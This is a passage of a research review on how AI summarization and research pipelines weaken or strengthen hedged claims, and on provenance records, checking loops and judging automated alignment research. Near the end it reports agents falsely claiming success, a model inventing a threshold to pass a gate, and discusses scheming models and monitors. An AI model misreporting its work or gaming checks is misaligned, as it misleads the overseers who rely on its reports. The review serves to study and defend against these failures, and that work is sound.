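Results were similar for medical notes. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarize notes for clinicians or rewrite them for patients, with and without an instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain. Of the diagnoses and findings that the models kept, 34–46% retained their original level of certainty without the instruction and 43–63% with it, depending on the model and task. Even with the instruction, the models turned 24–40% of them into definite statements and made at most about 2% of them more tentative.

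About a third of the benchmark's 9,184 items are firm denials such as "no pneumonia", so these rates don't measure hedges alone. Software extracted the items, and human reviewers judged only 82% of a sample correct.

Asking for compelling prose can work against instructions to keep claims within the evidence. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, asked two older OpenAI models to make hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions lost a hedge or gained a superlative or an unsupported number. When the prompt also contained rules tying claims to the evidence, 28 of 45 revisions still had at least one of these problems. The rules eliminated added superlatives, but the models kept removing hedges. This was a small preliminary test on three invented paragraphs, scored with word lists.

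Asking a model to judge the evidence for itself can lead it to add qualifications that the text does not support. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT models did this when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants, but not when simply asked to polish the text. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general request for accuracy can lead models to broaden conclusions. The safest instruction therefore seems to be to keep the certainty, scope and conditions that the source states, without adding or removing any.

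### Fixed vocabularies

An operator can also limit the words a model may use. Medicine, climate science and US intelligence have standards that link permitted phrases to a rating of the evidence or a range of probabilities.

GRADE is a system for rating how certain a body of medical evidence is. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* (Ciapponi, Belizán and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the standard statements that Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews, has adopted for use with GRADE. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a scale for the probability of an outcome. US intelligence analysts have a similar scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes as *Analytic Standards* (2015).

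| Standard | What it rates | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Certainty of the evidence | High: "X reduces Y". Moderate: "X probably reduces Y". Low: "X may reduce Y". Very low: "the evidence is very uncertain" |
| IPCC | Probability | "Virtually certain" (99–100%), "very likely" (90–100%), "likely" (66–100%), "about as likely as not" (33–66%), "unlikely" (0–33%), "very unlikely" (0–10%), "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) |
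| ICD 203 | Probability | "Almost certain" (95–99%), "very likely" (80–95%), "likely" (55–80%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "almost no chance" (1–5%) |

The same hedge can mean different things in different standards. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but only "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. In GRADE, "likely" is an alternative to "probably" and signals moderate certainty without specifying a percentage. A pipeline that draws on documents from several fields can therefore change a claim's meaning even when it copies the hedge exactly.

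GRADE keeps the size of an effect separate from the certainty of the evidence, so "may result in a large reduction" is legitimate. ICD 203 separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment, and forbids analysts from stating both in the same sentence. But according to a National Intelligence University research brief, the directive left confidence levels undefined, so analysts and agencies used them inconsistently.

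Someone has to rate the evidence before any of these vocabularies can help. A GRADE-style rating for the deception probe would probably be low, because the evidence covers only one benchmark and two small models. A low rating permits "probes may catch most deceptive answers" but not "probes catch most deceptive answers". A summarizing model can't recover the rating from an abstract's tone, but if the rating stays attached to the claim, every later step can use it to choose the right phrase, and software can detect a missing "may". GRADE was designed for questions such as whether a treatment works, so its criteria would need adapting. The operator would also have to add a place in each sentence for the models and tests covered.

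Readers often don't interpret probability terms as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) and found that they took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions.

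Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found much the same for ICD 203 in *Verbal probabilities*, an experiment with 924 people. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the standard when readers saw only the words, and 66% did when the range followed each word in brackets. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note helped little. An operator who adopts a vocabulary should therefore print the meaning next to the word every time.

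Ciapponi and colleagues recommend wording for GRADE's levels of certainty but do not test it on readers. AI systems may not separate these levels reliably. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the certainty of short medical statements, it was right 78% of the time. It did best on firm denials, worst on "possible" and second worst on "probable". The distinction between "possible" and "probable" is close to the one between GRADE's low and moderate levels.

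### A check-and-reject loop

Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized hedges fairly well when asked about them but often failed to preserve them when summarizing, which is a good reason to make checking a separate step. The loop below extracts each claim from a summary, finds the matching passage in the source, compares the two, and then accepts the claim, rewrites it or flags it for a person.

```
for claim in extract_claims(summary):
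    passage = find_passage(claim, source)
    if passage is missing:
        flag(claim)
        continue
    for attempt in 1, 2, 3:
        changes = compare(claim, passage)
        if there are no changes:
            accept(claim)
            break
        if attempt == 3:
            flag(claim)
        else:
            claim = rewrite(claim, passage, changes)

for caveat in main_caveats(source):
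    if caveat is missing from the accepted claims:
        flag(caveat)
```

Here, `source` has to be the original paper, not the previous summary. The second part checks for caveats that the summary left out, which a claim-by-claim comparison can't find.

The `compare` step should cover all five dimensions used earlier and show the judge each pair in both orders. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains a useful checklist for this step, which includes checking whether the summary omits hedges, changes a stated probability, attributes one study's claim to a broader consensus, or presents a hypothesis as established fact.

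Suppose the loop receives the sentence "Recent work shows that probes catch most deceptive answers in language models". It finds the source passage, which says that a probe caught 71% of deceptive answers on one benchmark in two small models. When the loop compares the two, it finds that the sentence widens the scope, omits the 71% figure and the restriction to one benchmark, and makes the attribution vaguer.

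A careless rewrite would be "Probes may catch most deceptive answers in language models". This adds a hedge that the measured result did not have and leaves the scope as wide as before. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says that calibrating a claim means adjusting its strength and scope together, not merely weakening it. The rewriter should restore whatever changed, as in "In two small models, a probe caught 71% of deceptive answers on one benchmark." This version is acceptable once the study's name is added.

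The loop will also make mistakes. It might reject "these results indicate that such probes could assist monitoring", which means nearly the same as the researchers' "suggests such probes may help monitoring". It might accept "a probe caught most deceptive answers on one benchmark in two small models", because the judge tends to miss omitted numbers.

We can estimate roughly how often this would happen from the trial of Belem and colleagues' judge, which caught 91% of strengthened claims and wrongly called 9% of unchanged ones stronger. The table applies these rates to 1,000 claims, assuming that each is either strengthened or unchanged.

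| Strengthened claims | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 182 | 18 | 72 | 72% |
| 50 | 46 | 4 | 86 | 35% |

As a pipeline improves, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If the rewriter adds a hedge for every flag, the loop will gradually make accurate summaries too cautious. The rewriter should be allowed to return a claim unchanged when it can't find the reported difference. Misses will probably be more common in practice than in the table, because the trial's changes were deliberate and real ones are often subtler.

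No one seems to have published a test of a loop like this for claim strength. Belem and colleagues proposed using a checker to reject rewrites that alter certainty, but did not test it. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a loop with the same structure for factual contradictions. Two models from different companies vote on each claim, and a separate model makes small edits only where the evidence of a contradiction passes a threshold. Using separate models for writing and checking seems worth copying, since a model may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

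Evidence from related tasks is encouraging. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent, guided only by a prompt, that reported success on all eight of its tasks, though none had passed verification. The gap between reported and verified success closed when the system itself enforced the checks. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports that XCIENTIST, a research system that links claims to records of their evidence, had fewer mismatches between claims and evidence than three other systems in all nine comparisons. Those systems differ in many ways, so the result can't show what a checking loop would achieve by itself.

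A gate can also lead a model to write whatever will pass it. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system that required every hypothesis to come with a numerical threshold for refuting it. For a historical topic with nothing to measure, the model invented a threshold under which a 20-year gap would count as refutation. A loop that only checks for hedges would probably lead the model to add them just to pass, which is another reason to compare each claim with a source passage.

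Reports that combine many sources need a more elaborate comparison, because a claim can match one passage and conflict with another. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses one agent to search all the cited documents for support and another to search them for limits and contrary results. A judge then groups this evidence by topic and scores the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more means that the claim is materially stronger than the evidence. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of claims from GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

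Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that having agents read the full documents would help, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. That may be true within a given system, but failing to open pages can't explain much of the difference between systems, because Luna was among the least affected.

People have to settle the claims that the loop flags. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the versions that clinicians approved. Clinicians left the hedging unchanged in about 90% of 62,811 sections, made 3,440 sections less certain, and made 2,516 more certain. Reviewers evidently correct hedging in both directions, though the study can't show how many errors they missed.

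Training could make some of this checking unnecessary. Belem and colleagues suggest training models on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalizing changes in certainty during reinforcement learning. Existing work mostly has a different goal. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) train models to express their own confidence in an answer. A summarizer needs to report the researchers' doubt even when the model is confident, so this training might not help and could conceivably make claim strengthening worse.

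### When hedges stop carrying information

All these defenses could make reports too cautious. Liao and colleagues show that this is a risk with some recent models. They had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs to hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. In paragraphs analyzing results, GPT-6-astra added 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none.

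GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims. Two PhD students compared a set of its rewrites with the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. In a small study, human readers found such rewrites harder to read. AI reviewers gave the rewrites higher scores, but gave lower scores when the qualifications were removed.

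This seems to contradict Macharla Vasu and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers mark down hedged papers, but the hedges may differ in kind. In that study, a model softened the wording throughout each paper, whereas GPT-6-astra's qualifications often address an objection a reviewer might raise. A pipeline in which an AI reviewer chooses the draft could therefore make the wording either more or less hedged.

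The excess hedging in Liao and colleagues' study came from revising text for review, and Du and colleagues saw little of it in summaries by older models. An operator using a recent GPT model should test for both dropped and added hedges. Papers themselves are not overloaded with hedges, at least in machine learning, where Jang and colleagues found few in abstracts.

Hedges can also become formulaic. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) examined the hedges in chest X-ray reports written by radiologists and by AI models trained for the task. The radiologists used a fairly balanced range, most often "likely". In all three versions of the trained model, "appears" became the most common hedge, and a few generic hedges grew more frequent.

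A hedge is informative only if a writer uses it more often for weakly supported claims than for well-supported ones. Suppose a model writes "may" in 90% of its weakly supported claims and 10% of its well-supported ones. Seeing "may" then raises the odds that a claim is weakly supported by a factor of 9. If the model instead writes "may" in 80% of its well-supported claims, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.1, and a reader can reasonably ignore the word. Operators can measure these two percentages on a sample of claims whose support they have rated.

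### Whether readers trust hedged claims less

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that readers noticed uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Their five experiments involved 5,780 people and included one on the BBC News website. Most of the fall in trust came from verbal statements that a figure was uncertain, while numerical ranges reduced trust less. These results are evidence against another objection to keeping hedges, that readers may distrust a report that admits uncertainty.

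Those experiments were about uncertain facts and figures, which are not quite the same as tentative research conclusions. But the survey by Peters and colleagues did use research conclusions, and hedging made them only slightly less credible.

A hedge should lower readers' trust in a weak claim. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 people in the US a graphic about eye protection and infection. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less than people told nothing about its quality, while those told it was high quality responded much like those told nothing. Readers apparently treat unlabeled evidence as strong, so leaving out a justified hedge misleads them.

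### Which hedges can go

A summary can drop a hedge if readers would still draw the same conclusion about how strong the evidence is, what it covers and who found it. This allows more cutting than a rule against touching hedges would:

- Remove duplicates. "These results suggest that probes may possibly help" can become "probes may help". GRADE's wording for low certainty also uses either "may" or "the evidence suggests", not both.
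- Replace a vague hedge with the fact behind it. "In some settings" can become "on one benchmark in two small models", which is harder to misread.
- Remove verbal fillers such as "sort of", but keep a speaker's "I'm not sure". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese medical videos tended to lose conversational hedges and gained fewer formal ones in return, so real doubt may have disappeared with the fillers.
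- Keep any hedge that marks an untested cause, an untested group or a result that might be due to chance, even if the summary has to leave out something else.

The remaining hedge belongs in the same sentence as the claim, since the press release trial suggested that hedges are more likely to be kept there than in a separate caveat. If neither the model nor the reviewer can tell what a hedge refers to, they should keep it until someone has checked the source.

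## Keeping each claim tied to its source

Checking a hedge against its source requires knowing which passage it came from, and that can be hard to work out by the third step of a pipeline. A provenance record stays attached to the claim and identifies the passage, however the wording changes.

### What a record contains

A provenance record for a research claim should contain:

- the exact wording of the source, including any hedges
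- the root source, with its version and section
- the type of evidence, such as an experiment or the researchers' own inference
- the conditions, such as which models and tests the result covers
- the support status, meaning whether anyone has checked that the passage backs the claim, and what they found
- the steps that the claim has passed through

In the deception probe example, the result and the inference need separate records. This is the record for the result after all three summaries in the original chain:

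```
id:              P1
source wording:  "The probe caught 71% of deceptive answers
                 on one benchmark."
root source:     Study A, version 1, results section
evidence:        one experiment
conditions:      two small models, one benchmark
support status:  supported (passage checked)
steps:           0  extracted from the full text
                 1  summary: benchmark omitted
                 2  summary: "most" for 71%, "language models"
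                 3  summary: "probes detect deception"
```

Everything above "steps" is unchanged since the pipeline extracted the claim. The third summary is still too strong, because keeping a record doesn't prevent a model from overstating a claim. But anyone who receives that summary can now use the record to write an accurate one without finding the first two.

The record for the inference would contain the words "suggests such probes may help monitoring", with "inferred from P1" as the evidence and "untested" as the status. Keeping the inference separate from the result makes it harder for a summarizer to state the result as broadly as the inference.

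A support status of "supported" means only that the passage backs the recorded wording, and the study itself could still be wrong. Until someone has checked the passage, the status should be "unchecked", even if a log shows that the AI system opened the paper. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. They call a link a "candidate" if a log shows only that content may have passed from a source to a claim.

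### Three existing formats

PROV is a general standard for describing how something came to exist. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published it in 2013 as a family of 12 documents, and *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) summarizes them. The central document, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), defines entities (such as a paper), activities (such as summarizing it) and agents (the people, organizations or software responsible). A pipeline could use PROV to record that the third summary was derived from the second, and that Study A was the primary source.

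That description would be equally valid if the third summary said "may detect" or "certainly detect". PROV has no built-in relation for "supports" or "contradicts", and no measure of uncertainty. *Modeling Uncertain Provenance and Provenance of Uncertainty in W3C PROV* (De Nies, Coppens and colleagues, 2013) proposes optional attributes for uncertainty. One gives the confidence, from 0 to 1, that a statement about provenance is right, and another gives the confidence in the content itself. A pipeline could record a confidence of 0.9 that a sentence came from Study A but only 0.3 that the sentence is true. Neither number records how sure the researchers sounded, so the source's wording still needs its own field.

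*PROV-AGENT* (2025), which extends PROV to AI agents, calls the standard widely adopted and notes that many systems for tracking workflows build on it. But a valid PROV record is only someone's account of what happened. According to the documentation for prov, a software library, two conflicting accounts can both be valid. A model that writes its own history could include steps it never took, so software should log the steps instead.

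Nanopublications are small, machine-readable records of single statements. *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (Groth, Gibson and Velterop, 2010) described them as core scientific statements with associated context. Each contains an assertion, its provenance, and details of who published it and when. The assertion was originally in a formal language, but *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues, 2013) proposed allowing English sentences too.

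In Kuhn and colleagues' scheme, sentences have to be "absolute", which means leaving out words like "probably" and any mention of how researchers made the discovery. The hedged inference about probes would become "Such probes help monitoring". Kuhn and colleagues wanted to record the uncertainty in the provenance part instead. They sketched a form on which an author could mark a statement as a hypothesis, probably true or established, but did not yet have a concrete proposal for storing this information. The design is reasonable if every reader checks both the assertion and its provenance, but an AI system that retrieves only the assertions will get the claims without their hedges.

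Nanopublications have found some use, but much of it is automated. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) counted 79,672 in one registry of the current network in May 2026. A single bot had signed about 41% of those that the team could attribute, and the ten most active signers had signed roughly 87%. Another registry listed 87,631 in August, according to Nanopub Registry. An older network, now an archive, holds around 11 million more, mostly unsigned. Many nanopublications aren't research claims. For example, the source for the 11 million figure, Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026), is a nanopublication that answers a frequently asked question.

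Micropublications come closest to what a pipeline needs. Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014) designed them in *Micropublications*, partly in response to Greenberg's findings about citation distortion. A micropublication keeps the claim in the researchers' own language, with its qualifiers, and links it to the statements, data and methods that support it. Other links mark challenges, so Study B, in which a probe failed on a larger model, could be linked as a challenge to Study A's claim. The format can also group similar statements under one representative wording without dropping their hedges. It preserves the wording a checker would have to compare, though it doesn't score uncertainty.

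Micropublications have probably been used less than the other two formats, though no public count seems to exist. Clark and colleagues noted that an earlier attempt at machine-readable abstracts had faltered because authors had little incentive to formalize their claims. This lack of incentive matters less in a pipeline, where software can create the records. For private use, a database table with the six fields above is enough. PROV becomes worthwhile when other organizations need to read the log.

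### A test with and without records

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) contains the most direct test of provenance records in a chain of AI systems. Cao and Dou used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 500 claims, each run three times. Every claim passed through five stages. At each stage, an AI agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next agent, but received no new evidence that could have justified a change.

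The agents ran on five small open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Granite 3.3. In the same-model chains, one model did all five stages. The mixed chain used all five models in the order listed. In the text-only condition, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other condition, each agent received the claim with a record of its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return both in a structured format.

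A language model then compared each version with the original claim. It had been trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. A version counted as equivalent if it and the original implied each other, and as expanded if it implied the original but the original did not imply it. The table shows the results after five stages.

| Compared with the original claim | Same model, text only | Same model, records | Mixed, text only | Mixed, records |
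|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contracted | 3.9% | under 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |

The records also reduced invented content. Cao and Dou split each final text into small factual units and checked each unit against the original claim and any available evidence. With text alone, an average of 31% of the units in same-model chains and 59% in the mixed chain had no support. With records, those figures fell to 2% and 3%.

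The next table shows that more than half of the mixed chain's loss happened at one stage, when Mistral took over. Mistral was always fourth, so the experiment can't separate Mistral's own tendencies from the effect of that position. This result doesn't show that mixing models is dangerous in itself. The last two columns of the table show how often the agent returned a complete record.

| Stage (model in the mixed chain) | Mixed, text only: equivalent | Mixed, records: equivalent | Mixed: record complete | Same model: record complete |
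|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Qwen) | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |
| 2 (Gemma) | 90.3% | 100% | 100% | 84.3% |
| 3 (Llama) | 79.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| 4 (Mistral) | 41.6% | 95.8% | 64.6% | 93.6% |
| 5 (Granite) | 31.3% | 95.7% | 99.9% | 91.5% |

Records did not recover at the fifth stage, despite its 99.9% pass rate. The test compares each agent's record with the one that agent received, so Granite could pass by faithfully copying a record that Mistral had damaged. Cao and Dou warn about this and do not report how many records stayed intact through the whole chain, but their figures allow a rough estimate. In the mixed chain, between 64.2% and 64.6% of runs passed at every stage. In the same-model chains, the share was between 52% and 84%, and about 60% if failures at different stages were independent.

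Some of these failures may be trivial. An agent had to return valid formatting, the right status, source and evidence, and a correct count of the steps so far, so a single miscounted step was enough to fail. Still, an operator has no reason to make a model retype a record. Software can store the record, give the model an identifier such as P1, and reattach the record afterward without errors.

### Whether the records or the copying helped

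The structured format may have worked simply by making the claim easy to copy. An agent asked to summarize plain text will probably write something new, but one that receives a claim in a field and has to return a claim in a field can repeat the sentence. In the first three stages of the mixed chain, the average difference in meaning between the original and the new version was 0.000 on the software's scale, which suggests that the models were repeating the claims almost word for word. With text alone, the difference had already reached 0.019 after the first stage.

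Mistral's results support the same conclusion. It kept 95.8% of claims equivalent but returned only 64.6% of records complete, so in at least 31% of runs it kept the claim equivalent without returning a complete record. Mistral had received the record in those runs, so its contents may still have helped, but reproducing them in full was evidently unnecessary.

Another possible explanation, more favorable to records, is that a status field lets an agent express doubt without changing the claim. None of the claims had adequate evidence, so a careful agent without that field might well have written that it could not verify one, and the comparison would count that sentence as a change. Some of the text-only chains' "errors" may therefore have been sensible, and Cao and Dou acknowledge that contradicting an unsupported claim does not make an output false.

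Researchers could find out which explanation is right by running the chain with the structured format but no provenance, and again with the full record written as ordinary prose. If the first version also kept about 96% of claims equivalent, the provenance would be adding almost nothing. They could also swap records between claims to see whether the models detect the mismatch. Cao and Dou leave testing the separate components to future work.

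FEVER's claims are short sentences that an agent can repeat whole, but a paper's findings come with numbers, conditions and caveats that somebody eventually has to condense. Condensing them is the hardest step in a research pipeline, and even a perfect copying system wouldn't do it. The models were also small, and a larger one might preserve more from text alone, leaving less for records to improve.

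The experiment provides little evidence about hedges in particular, because changing "may" to "is" would often count as expansion, but so would adding a date or a name. The threshold for treating one sentence as implying another was also low (a probability of 0.30), so some sentences that lost a hedge could have been counted as equivalent. The results are good evidence that a structured handoff keeps short claims stable. They are also a good reason to store the source's wording in a field that no model rewrites, though they don't show that the final report will be faithful to that wording.

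### How records fail, and what the checks cost

A claim can be bad even when its record is complete, and no existing benchmark would reveal every way this happens. *Autonomous Research Agents* finds none that checks the whole path from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. Wang and colleagues likewise found no benchmark in their catalog that covers a complete provenance chain, so an operator has to combine several checks.

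Comparing each part of a claim with the cited passage reveals when a real citation doesn't support the claim. *Dr.Credit* (2026) includes a prompt for this. Given the claim that a product launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, and a source that mentions only the launch, the model should report partial support. The prompt then has the model check all the cited sources together, since two passages can support a claim that neither supports alone. A report with 200 claims and two sources for each would need 400 separate checks and 200 joint ones, which is practical with a small model.

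A claim that fails the check may still have support in another source. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the citation attached to a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims, and so did pages that the agent had found but never cited. Those pages are worth searching before deleting a claim.

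*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* uses an automated checker's score only to decide which citations a person should see, because automated checkers disagree with one another. It sets the cutoff using citations that people have already labeled, so that the system flags at least a chosen share of the unsupported ones, such as 90%. This guarantee no longer holds if the pipeline's citations differ much from the labeled ones. The checker can be a 3-billion-parameter model that runs on the operator's own computer, so the labeling is likely to cost more than the computing.

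An operator can check a sample of each agent's sentences to find which agent introduces the errors. Hirsch and colleagues took up to ten sentences per agent from each of 20 research questions, or about 200 per agent.

A model can copy a record correctly and still ignore it when writing. For example, the record for P1 could arrive intact beside the sentence "Probes detect deception in language models". Cao and Dou's test of the record would pass because it checks only the fields. Catching the problem requires comparing the final prose with the source wording on the five dimensions, which takes two model calls per claim if the judge sees both orders. An operator can also test whether the pipeline uses its records at all by changing the status of 50 claims from "supported" to "contradicted" and running them again. If the prose stays the same, the models are ignoring the status field. This test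 needs only one extra run on a small sample and no labeling.

**A genuine source can report a wrong finding.** Suppose the benchmark in Study A labels many honest answers as deceptive. The quotation would be exact and the passage would support the claim, so every check so far would pass. Only new evidence about the finding can reveal the error. Clark and colleagues cite an audit in which a drug company's laboratory could reproduce just 11% of the academic findings it examined. Those findings were not a random sample of science, so the rate doesn't generalize, but the audit shows that an accurately cited finding may still fail to reproduce.

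The time needed to repeat a result varies widely. Two people could relabel 100 of the benchmark's answers in a day, and rerunning a probe on two small models might take another day, but repeating a clinical trial could take years. Repeating a result makes sense only for claims that a decision depends on. If an independent original source already exists, checking it first takes less work.

**A source may be corrected or retracted later.** Suppose the researchers find a bug and publish a second version of Study A in which the probe catches 58% of deceptive answers. The record still quotes version 1 accurately, so a support check against the saved passage will keep passing. The pipeline has to look up the current version before each use, which is why the record includes a version number. The lookup is easy when the source has a stable identifier.

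Both PROV and nanopublications can represent such changes. PROV's invalidation relation can record when something stopped being valid and what ended it. In the current nanopublication network, a retraction is itself a nanopublication that points to the original. According to *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing*, registries keep the original available but flag it as invalid. Anyone who saved a copy earlier won't see the flag unless they query a registry again.

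A contrary result like Study B is easier to miss because it doesn't lead to a retraction. To find one, someone has to repeat the forward and subject searches used to trace the claim, then read the papers. If a record changes, the operator must also correct the reports that used it. The operator can find a report in seconds if it stores the identifier P1 beside the sentence, but may never find one that contains only "probes detect deception".

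## Judging a report from automated alignment research

A provenance record can show where each sentence in a report came from, but a reader still has to decide whether to act on the report. This decision matters most in automated alignment research, where AI agents study how to make AI systems behave as intended, because a company may rely on the results when deciding whether to deploy its next model.

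### How correct papers can add up to a wrong answer

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that automated alignment research could badly mislead people even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They are concerned with the overall safety assessment, which combines many research outputs to estimate how likely it is that a new model is safe, meaning that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).

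Researchers can't measure safety directly, because nobody can give a powerful model a real opportunity to cause serious harm and wait to see what it does. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests and probes, and then judge what the results imply about how the model will behave once people are using it.

Many of these judgments are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Not every task without clear criteria is like this, since some are easy to check, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus. Their historical example of such an error is the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, despite a lack of evidence. If people train an agent on a task where they make errors like this, they will reward some wrong answers, and the agent's research is likely to contain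 errors that the same people don't notice.

AI agents' errors may also be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents make mistakes that people rarely would, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested could guess the test's purpose from the filename. They can also produce so much work that reviewers have to rush.

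Errors in different papers are also often correlated, because the agents share training data and the papers share methods and assumptions. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all may assume the same theory of how models behave. Even if every paper were correct within its stated uncertainty, a reader who treated the ten as independent would be far too confident.

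Some invented numbers show how large this mistake can be. Suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. A safe model would pass the tests in all ten papers, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so after ten passes the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then

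0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that a model with ten passes is scheming is

(0.2 × 0.101) ÷ (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

This is about a hundred times higher, even though the ten papers are unchanged. Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 2.4%.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes, as experiments did with the theory of the aether. The last step of the argument is that alignment researchers may not discover their mistakes in time, because a company might learn that its safety assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous model.

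Claim strengthening is involved in some of these steps but not others:

| Step in the argument | Does it involve claim strengthening? | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers judge safety through proxies | Yes, if a report turns "scored higher on honesty tests" into "is honest" | Comparing the wording with what the study measured |
| Some judgments are hard to supervise | No, because a report can state a bad judgment accurately | Testing the judgment itself, where possible |
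| Reviewers miss agents' errors | Sometimes: overselling is strengthening, but a badly designed experiment isn't | Comparing the report with the logs, or repeating the experiment |
| Papers share errors | No, because every paper can be worded correctly | Listing the shared assumptions |
| Someone combines the papers as if they were independent | Not in any one paper's claim, though the overall assessment sounds surer than the evidence allows | Recalculating as if a shared assumption might be false |

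An operator who restored every lost hedge would therefore still face most of these problems.

The argument is largely theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues cite real failures, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29% of samples that it had completed impossible coding tasks, but they add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. They write in the abstract that research outputs "will contain systematic, undetected errors", but in the body they write that AI-generated research is "likely to contain" systematic errors, which is safer to quote.

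### AI agents that build on each other's reports

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents do alignment research and read each other's work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open-weight models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each behavior, the work went as follows:

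1. Four "librarian" agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Each entry explained one method and how to reproduce it.
2. Five researcher agents read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results. Each chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before training anything. The system froze this paper and later published it unchanged beside the result, so the agent couldn't revise its reasoning to fit the outcome.
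3. One monitor read the code to look for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another compared the paper with the code, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail that someone would need to reproduce it.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.
5. The result went to a shared forum with a copy of the code, and the agent started its next attempt in a fresh session. This continued for up to 48 hours.

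This design prevents several kinds of claim strengthening. The scores on the forum come from the evaluator, so no agent can inflate them when passing them on. An agent that wants to build on another agent's method can read the code instead of relying on a description.

The survey has less protection, because neither monitor compares its entries with the research they describe. In one entry, an agent wrote that two recent works "show" that one training technique preserves a model's abilities "far better" than another. The printed extract gives precise settings for the technique but not the size of the benefit. If the entry overstates the evidence, the damage is limited because an agent that tries the technique soon gets a score for it, whereas a pipeline that only writes reports has no scores to correct its claims.

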